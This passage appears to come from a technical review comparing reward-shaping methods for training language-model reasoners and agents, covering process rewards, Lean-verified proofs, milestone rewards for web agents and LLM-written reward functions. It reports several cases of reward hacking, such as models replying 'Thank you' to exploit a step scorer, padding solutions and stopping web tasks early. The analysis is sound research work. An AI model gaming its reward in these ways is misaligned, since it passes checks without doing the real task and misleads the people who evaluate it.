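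When they added up the scores instead of taking the minimum, training collapsed after 25 updates. Their scorer gave high marks to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low marks to faulty calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum score, the model needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy as with answer rewards. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best version of each model saved during training.

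| Reward | General model, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics model, 7 billion | Mathematics model, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest step score only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed reward scored 82.5 and the other two rewards each scored 60.0. Without AMC23, the mixed reward's lead over rewarding answers alone shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. On the other two models, it still leads by more than 3 points.

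When the model was trained on step scores alone, reward hacking returned after about 270 updates, and the model began to reply with "Thank you" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it gave a harmless line a high score even though no solution followed. The idle solution in the example benefits in the same way. Without a reward for the answer, it ranks first under all four rules, because no way of combining the scores can correct a scorer that rates idle steps above difficult ones. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

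Answer checks also miss some flaws. In another run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker still accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### A valid step and a useful step

A step can be valid without bringing the answer closer. In the notebook problem, "12 is an even number" is true, and so is a second copy of 4 × 3 = 12, but neither helps. A person who labels steps for correctness could accept both. Gao and colleagues' automatic labels instead measure whether the solution can still reach the right answer after a given step. A useless true statement rarely prevents that, so it usually counts as correct too.

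A designer could measure progress by comparing the chance of success before and after a step. Suppose two of eight completions succeed before the step and six of eight succeed after it. The step has raised the success rate by 0.5. Repeating it would leave the rate unchanged and earn no reward. This measure is close to Laud's opportunity value, except that it uses the model's current success rate instead of the best possible one. It takes a lot of compute because every step needs many completions.

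Invalid steps can also be useful. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and reconsider its work. A scorer that penalizes every wrong line might discourage a model from trying an idea and then dropping it.

### Steps checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The writer builds the proof from *tactics*, commands such as applying a known theorem or simplifying an expression. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns Lean's error messages into rewards for individual steps. This removes the need for a trained scorer, which a model could learn to exploit.

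For each theorem, the model writes four complete proofs. Lean reports whether each is valid and, if not, where the errors are. Each tactic then gets a score:

- 1 if the whole proof is valid
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Tactics after the first error count as errors because they build on an invalid proof. The method takes each score and subtracts the fraction of the four proofs that succeeded. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which normally names the command.

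| Valid proofs out of four | Tactic in a valid proof | Tactic before the first error | Tactic at or after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | – | – |

When all four proofs fail, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward, but with this reward it still learns to avoid the failing tactics more strongly than the sound ones. A sound tactic in a failed proof never has a positive value in the table, so the model gains nothing by adding sound tactics to a failed proof. A superfluous tactic in a valid proof gets as much credit as a necessary one, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable.

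They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems and tested it on two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
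| The same, but −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward raised scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points in three columns and made no difference in the fourth. With a second model, the gains were 0.4 to 1.0 points. These differences are small, given that repeated tests of the same setting had standard deviations of up to 1 point.

The last row suggests that Lean's information about individual steps explains only part of the gain. In that version, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same score, so the reward reflects only whether the whole proof is valid. It still scored about as well as the full method on MiniF2F, and about a point lower on ProofNet. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic and from the penalties when all four proofs fail.

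Lean can check very reliably whether a step is valid, but it doesn't measure progress, so Kim and Yun's reward doesn't reflect whether a valid step helps the proof. In one case they describe, the model was working on Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model put nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and then called a tactic that could not handle the remaining goal. Only this last tactic counted as an error, because the nine substitutions were valid, though they brought the proof no closer.

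### Points taken from a known solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, reward progress directly. Their method needs one known solution to each training problem. A language model can extract a list of *reasoning points* from it, which are intermediate results such as a proved lemma, with the final answer as the last point. The program cuts each new attempt into segments, and a judge, usually another language model, counts how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count:

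reward = points reached after the segment − points reached before it

Trivial lines receive no reward, and neither does reaching a point on the list a second time. A solution that reaches the answer is treated as having reached every point on the list, so that other methods are not penalized.

| Attempt at a problem with five points | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches points 1 and 2, then adds ten trivial lines | 2 |
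| Reaches points 1 to 4 but not the answer | 4 |
| Reaches point 1, then finds the answer by another method | 5 |

Under the same rule, an agent that skipped square 5 by taking the corridor's side passage would receive the credit for that square when it reached the end.

Unlike a potential that returns to 0, the count keeps its value when an attempt fails, so failed attempts can earn different amounts. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are still the same as under the outcome reward if some policy reaches the answer with near certainty. Without such a policy, the best policies can differ. Suppose a model has two options within its length limit. It can attempt a full solution, which succeeds half the time and otherwise reaches none of the five points, or it can always reach four points without finishing. The full attempt is better under the outcome reward, but under the point reward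 it earns 2.5 on average, compared with 4 for the safer option.

The advantage should grow with the length of the problem. If a model has a 0.8 probability of reaching each point after reaching the previous ones, it completes a chain of eight points 17% of the time but a chain of 24 only 0.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested this on artificial word problems that require chains of different lengths. The table shows success rates after equal amounts of training.

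| Reward | Chain of 8 | Chain of 16 | Chain of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Process: a language model checks whether each segment is logically consistent | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Share of points reached, paid for the attempt as a whole | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points reached, paid segment by segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

The outcome reward did slightly better than the segment-by-segment version on short chains but hardly helped on longer ones. Rewarding logical consistency was worse than the outcome reward at every length. These results seem to strongly favor measuring progress over validity, though the difference may come partly from extra knowledge, since the judge of progress was given the points of the correct solution.

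The results on ordinary mathematics problems are mixed. The model trained with point rewards solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the outcome reward. It also scored higher on the HMMT 2025 competition, 37.9% to 35.4%, but lower on AIME 2025, 53.5% to 56.0%.

Point rewards are most clearly useful on problems that a model almost never solves. Fu and colleagues chose problems on which the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. On these, point rewards worked better than all the other methods, including one that starts the model partway through the known solution. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt did better in tests with 16,000 than a model trained with 8,000. The model trained with 8,000 could occasionally reach the answer in time and learned to guess early, whereas the one trained with 4,000 never could, so all its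 reward came from the intermediate points.

The method still depends on incomplete knowledge, because the list covers only one way of solving the problem. An attempt that takes a different approach gets full credit if it succeeds but may get none if it fails one step from the end. On problems the model never solves, training can therefore steer it toward the listed approach even if another would suit it better.

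The judge can also make mistakes. To test it, Fu and colleagues gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the known solution and compared the judge's counts with how often the model then finished correctly. The rank correlation was 0.86 with instructions chosen for this purpose and 0.77 with standard ones.

### Process and outcome rewards compared in 2026

One comparison on a very small model strongly favors process rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the known solution.

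| Weight on the process reward | Weight on the outcome reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The last calculation in such a solution normally produces the answer, so this process reward partly measures the outcome. It also rewards padding. A solution with two matching steps out of three scores 0.67, and writing one of the matching steps seven more times raises the score to 0.9. The researchers penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the known one, but this was not enough. On a sample of 45 problems, training on the process reward alone produced solutions that differed from the known solution's length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome reward. Of these solutions, 22% were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome reward. The paper's abstract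 reports both differences in the opposite direction.

A more cautious design for larger models uses step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem fails and the outcome reward therefore provides no learning signal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests several scorers in this role on six mathematics benchmarks. Only the paper's own scorer improved substantially on outcome rewards. Its largest lead over an established scorer was nearly 8 points, on AIME problems.

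## Milestone rewards for web-browsing and travel-planning agents

A web agent clicks, types and searches, and each action can bring up a page its designer has never seen, whereas a language model solving a mathematics problem only adds to its own text. The task reward is still sparse, because a judge decides only at the end whether the agent did what the user asked. In March, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) described MiRA, a method for training such agents. The team published a revised account in November, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026).

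They tested it in WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and the code-sharing site GitLab. Before training anything, they sorted failed attempts by type. The most common failure was getting stuck partway and repeating the same actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, did this in 48% of its attempts. The November paper describes such figures as shares of failures, but they seem to be shares of all attempts, because Gemini's failure types add up to only 75% and the remaining 25% is close to its success rate. On that reading, getting stuck accounts for nearly two-thirds of its failures.

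### Four milestones for each task

MiRA needs milestones for more than a thousand tasks, so Gemini 2.5 Pro writes them. It receives the task and a screenshot of the first page and must name exactly four. To find an invoice's total, for example, the agent should open the invoice section, search for the invoice, open its details and read the total. The instructions include two worked examples for each type of website, in shuffled order so that Gemini doesn't copy a fixed pattern. During training, Gemini also checks which milestones the agent has reached after each action.

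Wang and colleagues compared these checks with the final outcomes of a trained agent. The agent succeeded in 79% of the attempts that reached all four milestones, but only 60% of its successful attempts had reached all four. The number of milestones reached works better as a rough measure of progress. A randomly chosen successful attempt had reached more milestones than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

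The next step turns the milestones into a progress label for every action. If the agent has reached j of K milestones and is a fraction f of the way through the steps to the next one, the label is

progress = (j + f) / K

One example in the March paper has three milestones, which the agent reaches at steps 2, 4 and 6. It then scrolls, checks its work and finishes at step 9.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
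|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The label reaches 1 at the end of the attempt instead of at the last milestone, so the closing actions count as progress too.

These labels depend on how the attempt ended, so they aren't available while the agent is acting. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second language model, the *potential critic*, to estimate progress from the task, the actions so far and the current page. They first trained it on two other agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks, then kept updating it as MiRA's agent learned. They used only successful attempts, and in the first round they also excluded any with 15 or more steps or long runs of the same action.

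### From an estimate to a reward

If P is the critic's estimate, the reward for a step from s to s′ becomes

R′ = R + α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

The weight α is 0.3. In the example above, a perfect critic would give the agent 0.05 for each of the first four steps and 0.02 for each of the last five. The agent therefore earns reward on the way to a milestone as well as on reaching it, and loses reward if its estimated progress falls.

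The formula resembles potential-based shaping but lacks the discount factor before P(s′). The estimate also doesn't return to 0 at the end, so an agent that fails after three of four milestones keeps the reward for those three. The progress rewards total at most 0.3 before discounting, compared with 1 for success.

MiRA also has an ordinary value critic, V, which estimates the chance of success and learns only from final outcomes. The agent learns from a mixture of a one-step estimate and the complete return G, which includes the progress rewards:

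target = λ × [R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ) × [G − V(s)]

λ sets the mixture. Training makes actions with a positive target more likely and those with a negative target less likely, but it also holds the agent close to an earlier version of itself. Keeping the critics separate seems to help. In a smaller experiment, the agent solved 36.4% of tasks with separate critics, 32.8% when the value critic learned from the shaped rewards, and 30.9% with no progress rewards.

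Success also depends heavily on the shaping weight, α. In a search over α, the success rate rose from 30.9% with no shaping to 31.5% at 0.1 and 36.4% at 0.3, then fell below the unshaped rate, to 28.5% at 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks in this search as a held-out set. However, all five rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the benchmark they used for their main results. If they chose α on the same tasks, the main results are somewhat inflated.

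A simple calculation shows how a large weight can change the best policy. Suppose the agent can finish a task in eight actions by a route with no milestones, so that its estimated progress stays at 0 until the last action and then jumps to 1. Another route takes ten actions, and progress rises by 0.1 on each. With MiRA's discount factor of 0.9, the shaped returns are:

| α | Eight actions, no milestones | Ten actions, all milestones |
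|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Above about 0.53, an agent that maximizes the shaped return takes the longer route, because that route gives most of its progress rewards earlier. The missing discount factor also lets the agent gain slightly by moving back and forth between two levels of progress. With α at 0.3, alternating between 0.25 and 0.5 forever would add only about 0.04 to the shaped return.

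### What the progress rewards added

The main experiment used Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. WebArena-Lite is a checked selection of 165 tasks, and the full WebArena has 812, some of which may be impossible. DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement learning methods for such agents.

| Training | WebArena-Lite | Full WebArena |
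|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | – |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 30.9 | 18.8 |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3 | – |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0 | 30.4 |

Imitation accounts for two-thirds of the rise from 6.4% to 43.0% that the papers emphasize. The gain over WebRL was about 8 points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. It was largest on the shop's administration pages (40.0% to 54.3%) and on GitLab (43.3% to 56.7%), where tasks often require a fixed sequence of steps. There was no gain on the map. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 23.0%, but it had no training on these websites, so that comparison is weak evidence about progress rewards.

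The gain was smaller with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. MiRA reached 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The WebRL paper had reported 42.4% for the same model in its own set-up.

Removing parts of MiRA gives more direct evidence. All versions started at about 31%, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Version | Success after six rounds of training |
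|---|---|
| Full method | 43% |
| Without progress rewards | about 35% |
| Learning only from one-step estimates | about 37% |
| Different rule for updating the agent | about 33% |

At first, the version that relied on one-step estimates fell to about 25%, because the agent was learning from a value critic that was still inaccurate.

So the progress rewards added about 8 points with Gemma. Some of this gain may come from extra knowledge rather than better use of the agent's own experience, because Gemini wrote the milestones and the potential critic first learned from an agent already trained with WebRL. Some may also come from offsetting the discount. The value critic estimates the undiscounted chance of success, while the return G is discounted. If an attempt succeeds on the tenth action, the return at the first action is 0.39. If the critic estimates a 43% chance of success at that point,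 G − V is negative, and this part of the target makes the first action less likely even though the attempt succeeded. Progress rewards like those of the ten-action route add 0.20, which is enough to reverse the sign. A comparison with γ close to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from offsetting the discount.

### When the milestones are wrong

One task is to like all the posts by a certain user in a certain forum. Gemini's first milestone is to open the forum, but in Wang and colleagues' example attempt, the agent works from the user's profile page, which lists that user's posts. An agent that succeeds this way can miss that milestone without making a mistake.

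The calculation above assumed that the eight-action route still received the full progress reward at the end. If the critic's estimate instead stays at 0 for that whole route, including the finish, the ten-action route becomes better once α exceeds 0.14, and the weight of 0.3 is well above that. MiRA then has the same fault as the bonus in the corridor with the side passage, though the critic can learn to recognize an alternative route once some successful attempts have used it.

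Adding milestones doesn't eliminate the mismatch between reaching them and succeeding at the task. Going from three milestones to six raised the success rate of attempts that reached every milestone from 73% to 85%, but the share of successful attempts that reached every milestone fell from 61% to 56%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro itself carried out the tasks with four milestones, these figures were 90% and 76%, so some of the mismatch comes from weaker agents taking unusual routes or finishing badly.

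The March paper argues, unconvincingly, that a useless milestone will lose its influence because the critic will be unable to predict progress from it. The critic learns to predict milestones rather than success, so it can still predict a useless one if successful agents usually reach it. It also never learns from failed attempts, so it may give a high estimate to a dead end that resembles a successful attempt, and only the value critic can correct for this.

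If the agent can't reach even the first milestone, the progress rewards give it little help. Wang and colleagues say their method mainly lets an agent get further in tasks it can already start.

Some errors come from the task reward instead, so better milestones would not fix them. After training with MiRA, the agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after imitation. But it stopped with a wrong answer in about 31%, more often than before MiRA. The judge used in training often accepts an attempt for ending on the right page and doesn't check the answer, so training often rewarded the agent for stopping as soon as it got there.

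### What changed between March and November

The progress reward has the same formula in both papers, but the claims about it differ. In March, Wang and colleagues wrote that the progress rewards could not bias the agent away from the true task, since the value critic learned only from final outcomes. That doesn't follow, because the agent still learns from R′. In November, they wrote that the invariance theorem does not apply and that the progress rewards can change the learned policy.

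The descriptions of the training data also conflict. The March paper says that people selected the pool of 1,573 training tasks and that the imitation stage used the WebArena-Lite dataset. According to the November paper, a language model wrote those tasks, and imitation used separate tasks that don't overlap with the test. That paper also describes a search for overlap that removed near-duplicates but could not rule out every similarity. Overlap would raise the scores of all the trained agents, so it matters more for the comparison with Gemini than for the one with WebRL.

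The March paper also tested milestones without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro received its own four milestones as a checklist and reviewed them before each action. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, but each step took about 17 seconds longer. MiRA's progress rewards produced a similar gain, so showing the agent the subgoals may be enough if the designer can accept slower actions.

### Partial credit for a travel plan

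A designer can also reward partial success at the end of an attempt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip by searching a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A program then checks the finished plan against eight commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget or a ban on flights.

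For each of these two groups, the program calculates the share of checks that the plan passes and gives a further point if it passes all of them. The plan is a success only if it passes every check in both groups. Wu and colleagues used these scores to build four rewards:

- The **dense** reward adds up all the scores, including the shares.
- The **semi-sparse** reward gives one point for each group in which the plan passes everything, and another for success.
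- The **success-only** reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
- The **staged** reward starts as the dense reward and changes to the success-only reward during training.

The rewards treat failed plans very differently, as these examples for a user with two requirements show.

| Failed plan | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 4 of 8 rules and 1 of 2 requirements | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
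| Passes all 8 rules and 1 of 2 requirements | 2.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes 7 of 8 rules and both requirements | 2.88 | 1 | 0 |

"Dense" here means that many different plans earn some reward. The agent still receives all of it at the end, so it doesn't learn which search or decision caused a problem, but MiRA's progress rewards assign credit to individual actions.

Wu and colleagues first trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to imitate 1,198 successful plans, which used about nine searches on average. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,000 new requests, generating eight plans per request. The "travel" columns show the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which the plan succeeded. The "questions" columns show average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks, where the agent could search Wikipedia. The models were not trained on these questions.

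| Training | 1.5 billion parameters: travel | Questions | 3 billion: travel | Questions | 7 billion: travel | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | **62.8** | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | **25.6** | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | **42.9** |
| Success-only | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Staged | **34.9** | 16.9 | **49.9** | **35.0** | 57.0 | 41.1 |

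### Smaller differences than the ranking suggests

On travel planning, the staged reward worked best for the two smaller models and the dense reward worked best for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need detailed guidance first and a simpler goal later, while large ones can use the detailed reward throughout. They also conclude that rewarding success alone is not enough, because it never gave the best results.

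The evidence for this is fairly weak. The success-only reward trailed the best reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points at the three model sizes. With 1,000 test requests, each result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting differences between training runs. The success-only reward also beat the semi-sparse reward at two of the three sizes. The clearest difference on travel planning is the 5.8 points between the dense and staged rewards for the largest model.

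The success-only reward probably worked this well because imitation had already made success fairly common. If every request were equally hard, a model that succeeds 6.9% of the time would produce at least one success among eight plans for 44% of requests. A model that succeeds 19.7% of the time would do so for 83%. Without imitation, the smaller models never succeeded, so a success-only reward would have given them nothing to learn from.

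Moving from a dense to a sparse reward is sensible in principle. The partial scores give the agent something to learn from while it still fails nearly every time. Once they are removed, only success is rewarded, so the final stage has the same best policies as the task itself. But the agent must train long enough in that stage to correct any bad habits from the earlier one, and a sudden change may leave it with too few successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues suggest fading out MiRA's progress rewards in a similar way, but they did not test it.

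Other training choices mattered more than the reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the staged reward, its success rate was 25.9% after training only on hard requests and 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. For the smallest model with the semi-sparse reward, two methods that explore more widely raised the success rate from 30.1% to 36.9% and 37.5%, a larger gain than any change of reward produced. With the largest model and the dense reward, the same methods lowered the success rate by over 4 percentage points.

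### Skills that carry over to other tasks

The dense reward gave the largest model its best travel score but lowered its average on the questions from 41.9 to 36.7. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to the details of travel plans.

Density alone doesn't explain the pattern, though. The success-only reward also lowered the largest model's score, to 38.7. The staged reward was best for both travel and questions with the middle model, but with the smallest it was best for travel and worst for questions. Doubling the training requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the middle model's travel score by only 0.9 points and lowered its question average from 35.0 to 32.2.

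The semi-sparse reward is the safest choice in these results if the agent will also do other work. It improved on imitation in question answering at every model size, and in travel planning it was never more than 5 points behind the best reward. But all seven benchmarks test only searching for facts, so the ranking might differ for an agent that writes code or uses websites.

### Penalties for clear errors only

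MiRA relies on a large model to judge the agent's progress, and that model can be wrong. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this by penalizing only errors that the environment reveals. Its agent works in text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. The agent names its own subgoal, such as finding a roll of toilet paper, and works on it until it judges the subgoal complete. It then replaces the detailed record of that subgoal with a short summary, so that old details don't distract it later.

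The agent receives a penalty in four cases:

- Its subgoal mentions an object or container that isn't there.
- It ends a subgoal on a failure message such as "Nothing happens", in an attempt that later succeeds.
- It repeats an action within a subgoal and gets the same response.
- Its output has the wrong format.

Diao and colleagues say they chose this design because simple rules reduce the risk of reward hacking and need no extra model to score each step. The claim about reward hacking is plausible because a step's conduct can score at most 0. An agent therefore can't gain from adding steps that merely look useful, whereas the language models that padded their mathematical solutions could.

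They tested the effect by removing all four penalties. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | 3 billion: without penalties | With penalties | 7 billion: without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 90.3 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| VirtualHome (household tasks) | 57.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 57.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 71.5 |

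The penalties added between 2 and 8 points. They also reduced the average number of steps on ALFWorld from 20.7 to 16.5, as one would expect if the agent repeated itself less. The experiment doesn't show which penalty helped most, and some of the gain may come from better formatting. It also doesn't compare penalties with bonuses for apparent progress, so the preference for penalties rests on the argument above. In the paper's results for ALFWorld, two training methods and the 3-billion-parameter version without subgoals have identical numbers in all seven columns, which suggests a copying error.

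Penalties for errors carry the risk that an agent will learn to avoid trying. In this method, each step's score is the final task reward plus any penalty. The program turns these scores into advantages as GRPO does. Suppose success is worth 1, an error costs 0.1, and a tenth of all steps contain errors. The steps then have these advantages:

| Step | Every attempt fails | Half the attempts succeed |
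|---|---|---|
| Without error, in a successful attempt | – | 1.02 |
| With error, in a successful attempt | – | 0.82 |
| Without error, in a failed attempt | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| With error, in a failed attempt | −3.00 | −1.18 |

When some attempts succeed, the penalty makes only a small difference, and training still encourages a step with an error if it belongs to a successful attempt. When every attempt fails, the agent learns only from the penalty. It learns to avoid errors, but steps without errors become more likely even if they were useless. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with it. Repeating one action counts as an error, but the agent could wander among rooms and containers without penalty. The results give no sign that this happened often. The models solved most ALFWorld tasks, so groups in which every attempt failed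 were probably rare there by the end of training.

### Which methods leave the best policy unchanged

None of these methods satisfies the conditions of the invariance theorem throughout training. MiRA uses the idea of a difference between potentials, while the other two don't use potentials.

| Method | Why the theorem doesn't apply | When the best policy still stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA | No discount factor before P(s′), and the estimate doesn't return to 0 at the end | When α is too small to make a worse route look better |
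| Dense or semi-sparse travel reward | The agent keeps partial credit for a failed plan | When some policy always succeeds |
| Staged travel reward | The same, until the reward changes | In the final stage, where only success counts |
| HIPIF | The agent never gets a penalty back | When some policy always succeeds without errors |

The travel rewards depend on the same condition as the point rewards in mathematics, and a hard request might not meet it. Under the semi-sparse reward, for example, an agent that always follows the commonsense rules but exceeds the budget earns 1 per plan, while an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.9.

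MiRA could meet the theorem's conditions on the reward if the designers multiplied P(s′) by the discount factor and set the final estimate to 0. They would also have to handle changes in the critic correctly. But these fixes could remove much of the benefit, because MiRA learns partly from complete returns, where the intermediate potentials cancel out, so the signal would remain only in the one-step part of the target.

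## Reward functions written by language models

In MiRA, a language model named the milestones, and the designers chose the formula that turned them into reward. A language model can also write the whole reward function as a short program. One early system, Eureka, gave a model the source code of a simulated task, had it write several reward functions, and used statistics from training to improve the best one. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

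Reward functions written by language models vary a lot in quality. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. After equal training, the arm succeeded 89% of the time with the best function and never with the worst. Eureka addresses this by generating many functions and keeping the best. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for mistakes in the bad functions and had the model correct them.

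### Writing and revising the code

Most of their tasks are MiniGrid mazes, where the agent receives a reward of about 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. The model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, is given a description of the maze and a list of the facts its program can use, including the agent's position, what it is carrying, and a short text describing the latest event, such as opening a door. The instructions recommend rewarding each subgoal only once, with a value of 0.1 to 0.3. The model returns a Python function that calculates the shaped reward for each step. The function can store information during an episode, such as whether it has already given the reward for the key.

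The rest resembles ordinary debugging:

1. A program tests the function on dummy data and requests a new one if it crashes.
2. An agent trains with the function for 500 episodes, using PPO.
3. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, the model gets its code back with the success rate, the average reward and any warnings, and writes a new version.
4. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

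The program warns of reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the bonuses are too weak. A third warning, for stalled learning, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it never appears in these trials.

### Two common mistakes

Wang and colleagues classified the main fault in 49 revised functions. In 23 it was *reward flooding*, in which a reward given at every step outweighs the reward for the task. In 17 the model had made an error about the environment, for example by treating the code number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. One function gave too little reward, and the other eight had mixed faults or no clear fault.

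One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. With γ = 0.99, these rewards can add up to a discounted total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

A bonus for reaching a milestone, paid once, is much safer. Wang and colleagues compare it to a potential that records which milestones the agent has reached:

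Φ = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

When the agent reaches the first milestone, m₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the potential rises by b₁, the bonus for that milestone. The comparison is only approximate, because the code ignores the discount factor and never subtracts the bonuses at the end. A one-time bonus can therefore still make a detour worthwhile. But it doesn't grow with the length of the episode, whereas a bonus at every step gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

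### One function before and after repair

The following function is for DoorKey 8×8, a maze in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to the goal. In plain words, the model's first version was:

```
reward = task reward
if the agent picks up the key for the first time: add 0.2
if the agent opens the door for the first time:   add 0.25
if it holds the key and the door is still shut:   add 0.01 (every step)
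if over 80% of the time has passed:               subtract 0.02 (every step)
```

The 0.01 reward for holding the key adds up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 if the agent holds it forever, leaving aside the late penalty. Opening the door ends this reward and gives only 0.25, so an agent that hasn't found the goal does better by keeping the door shut. Once it knows about the goal, the agent gains 0.01 by waiting another step but loses 1% of the value of everything that follows. Opening the door at once is then better if the goal is no more than about 28 steps away. The goal is normally that close in such a small maze, so the fault probably slows learning without changing the best policy.

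The final version was:

```
reward = task reward
if the agent picks up the key for the first time: add 0.2
if the agent opens the door for the first time:   add 0.3
if it has stayed on one square for over 60 steps: subtract 0.05 (every step)
```

The success rate in the 500-episode trials was 29% with the first version, 67% after one revision and 78% after two. It reached 99% after full training, but that agent trained for six times as many episodes, so the rise from 29% to 99% overstates the effect of the revisions.

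Wang and colleagues also credit the final version with tracking how far the agent has got in each room. The code records this, but no reward depends on the record, so it can't have guided the agent. Their warnings couldn't have prompted these repairs either, because by the published thresholds neither active warning appears when the success rate is 29% or higher. The model more likely followed the revision prompt's general advice not to give bonuses at every step.

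### Results in thirteen tasks

The table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs in most cases. The last two rows show average returns instead, because running has no definite point of success.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first version | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
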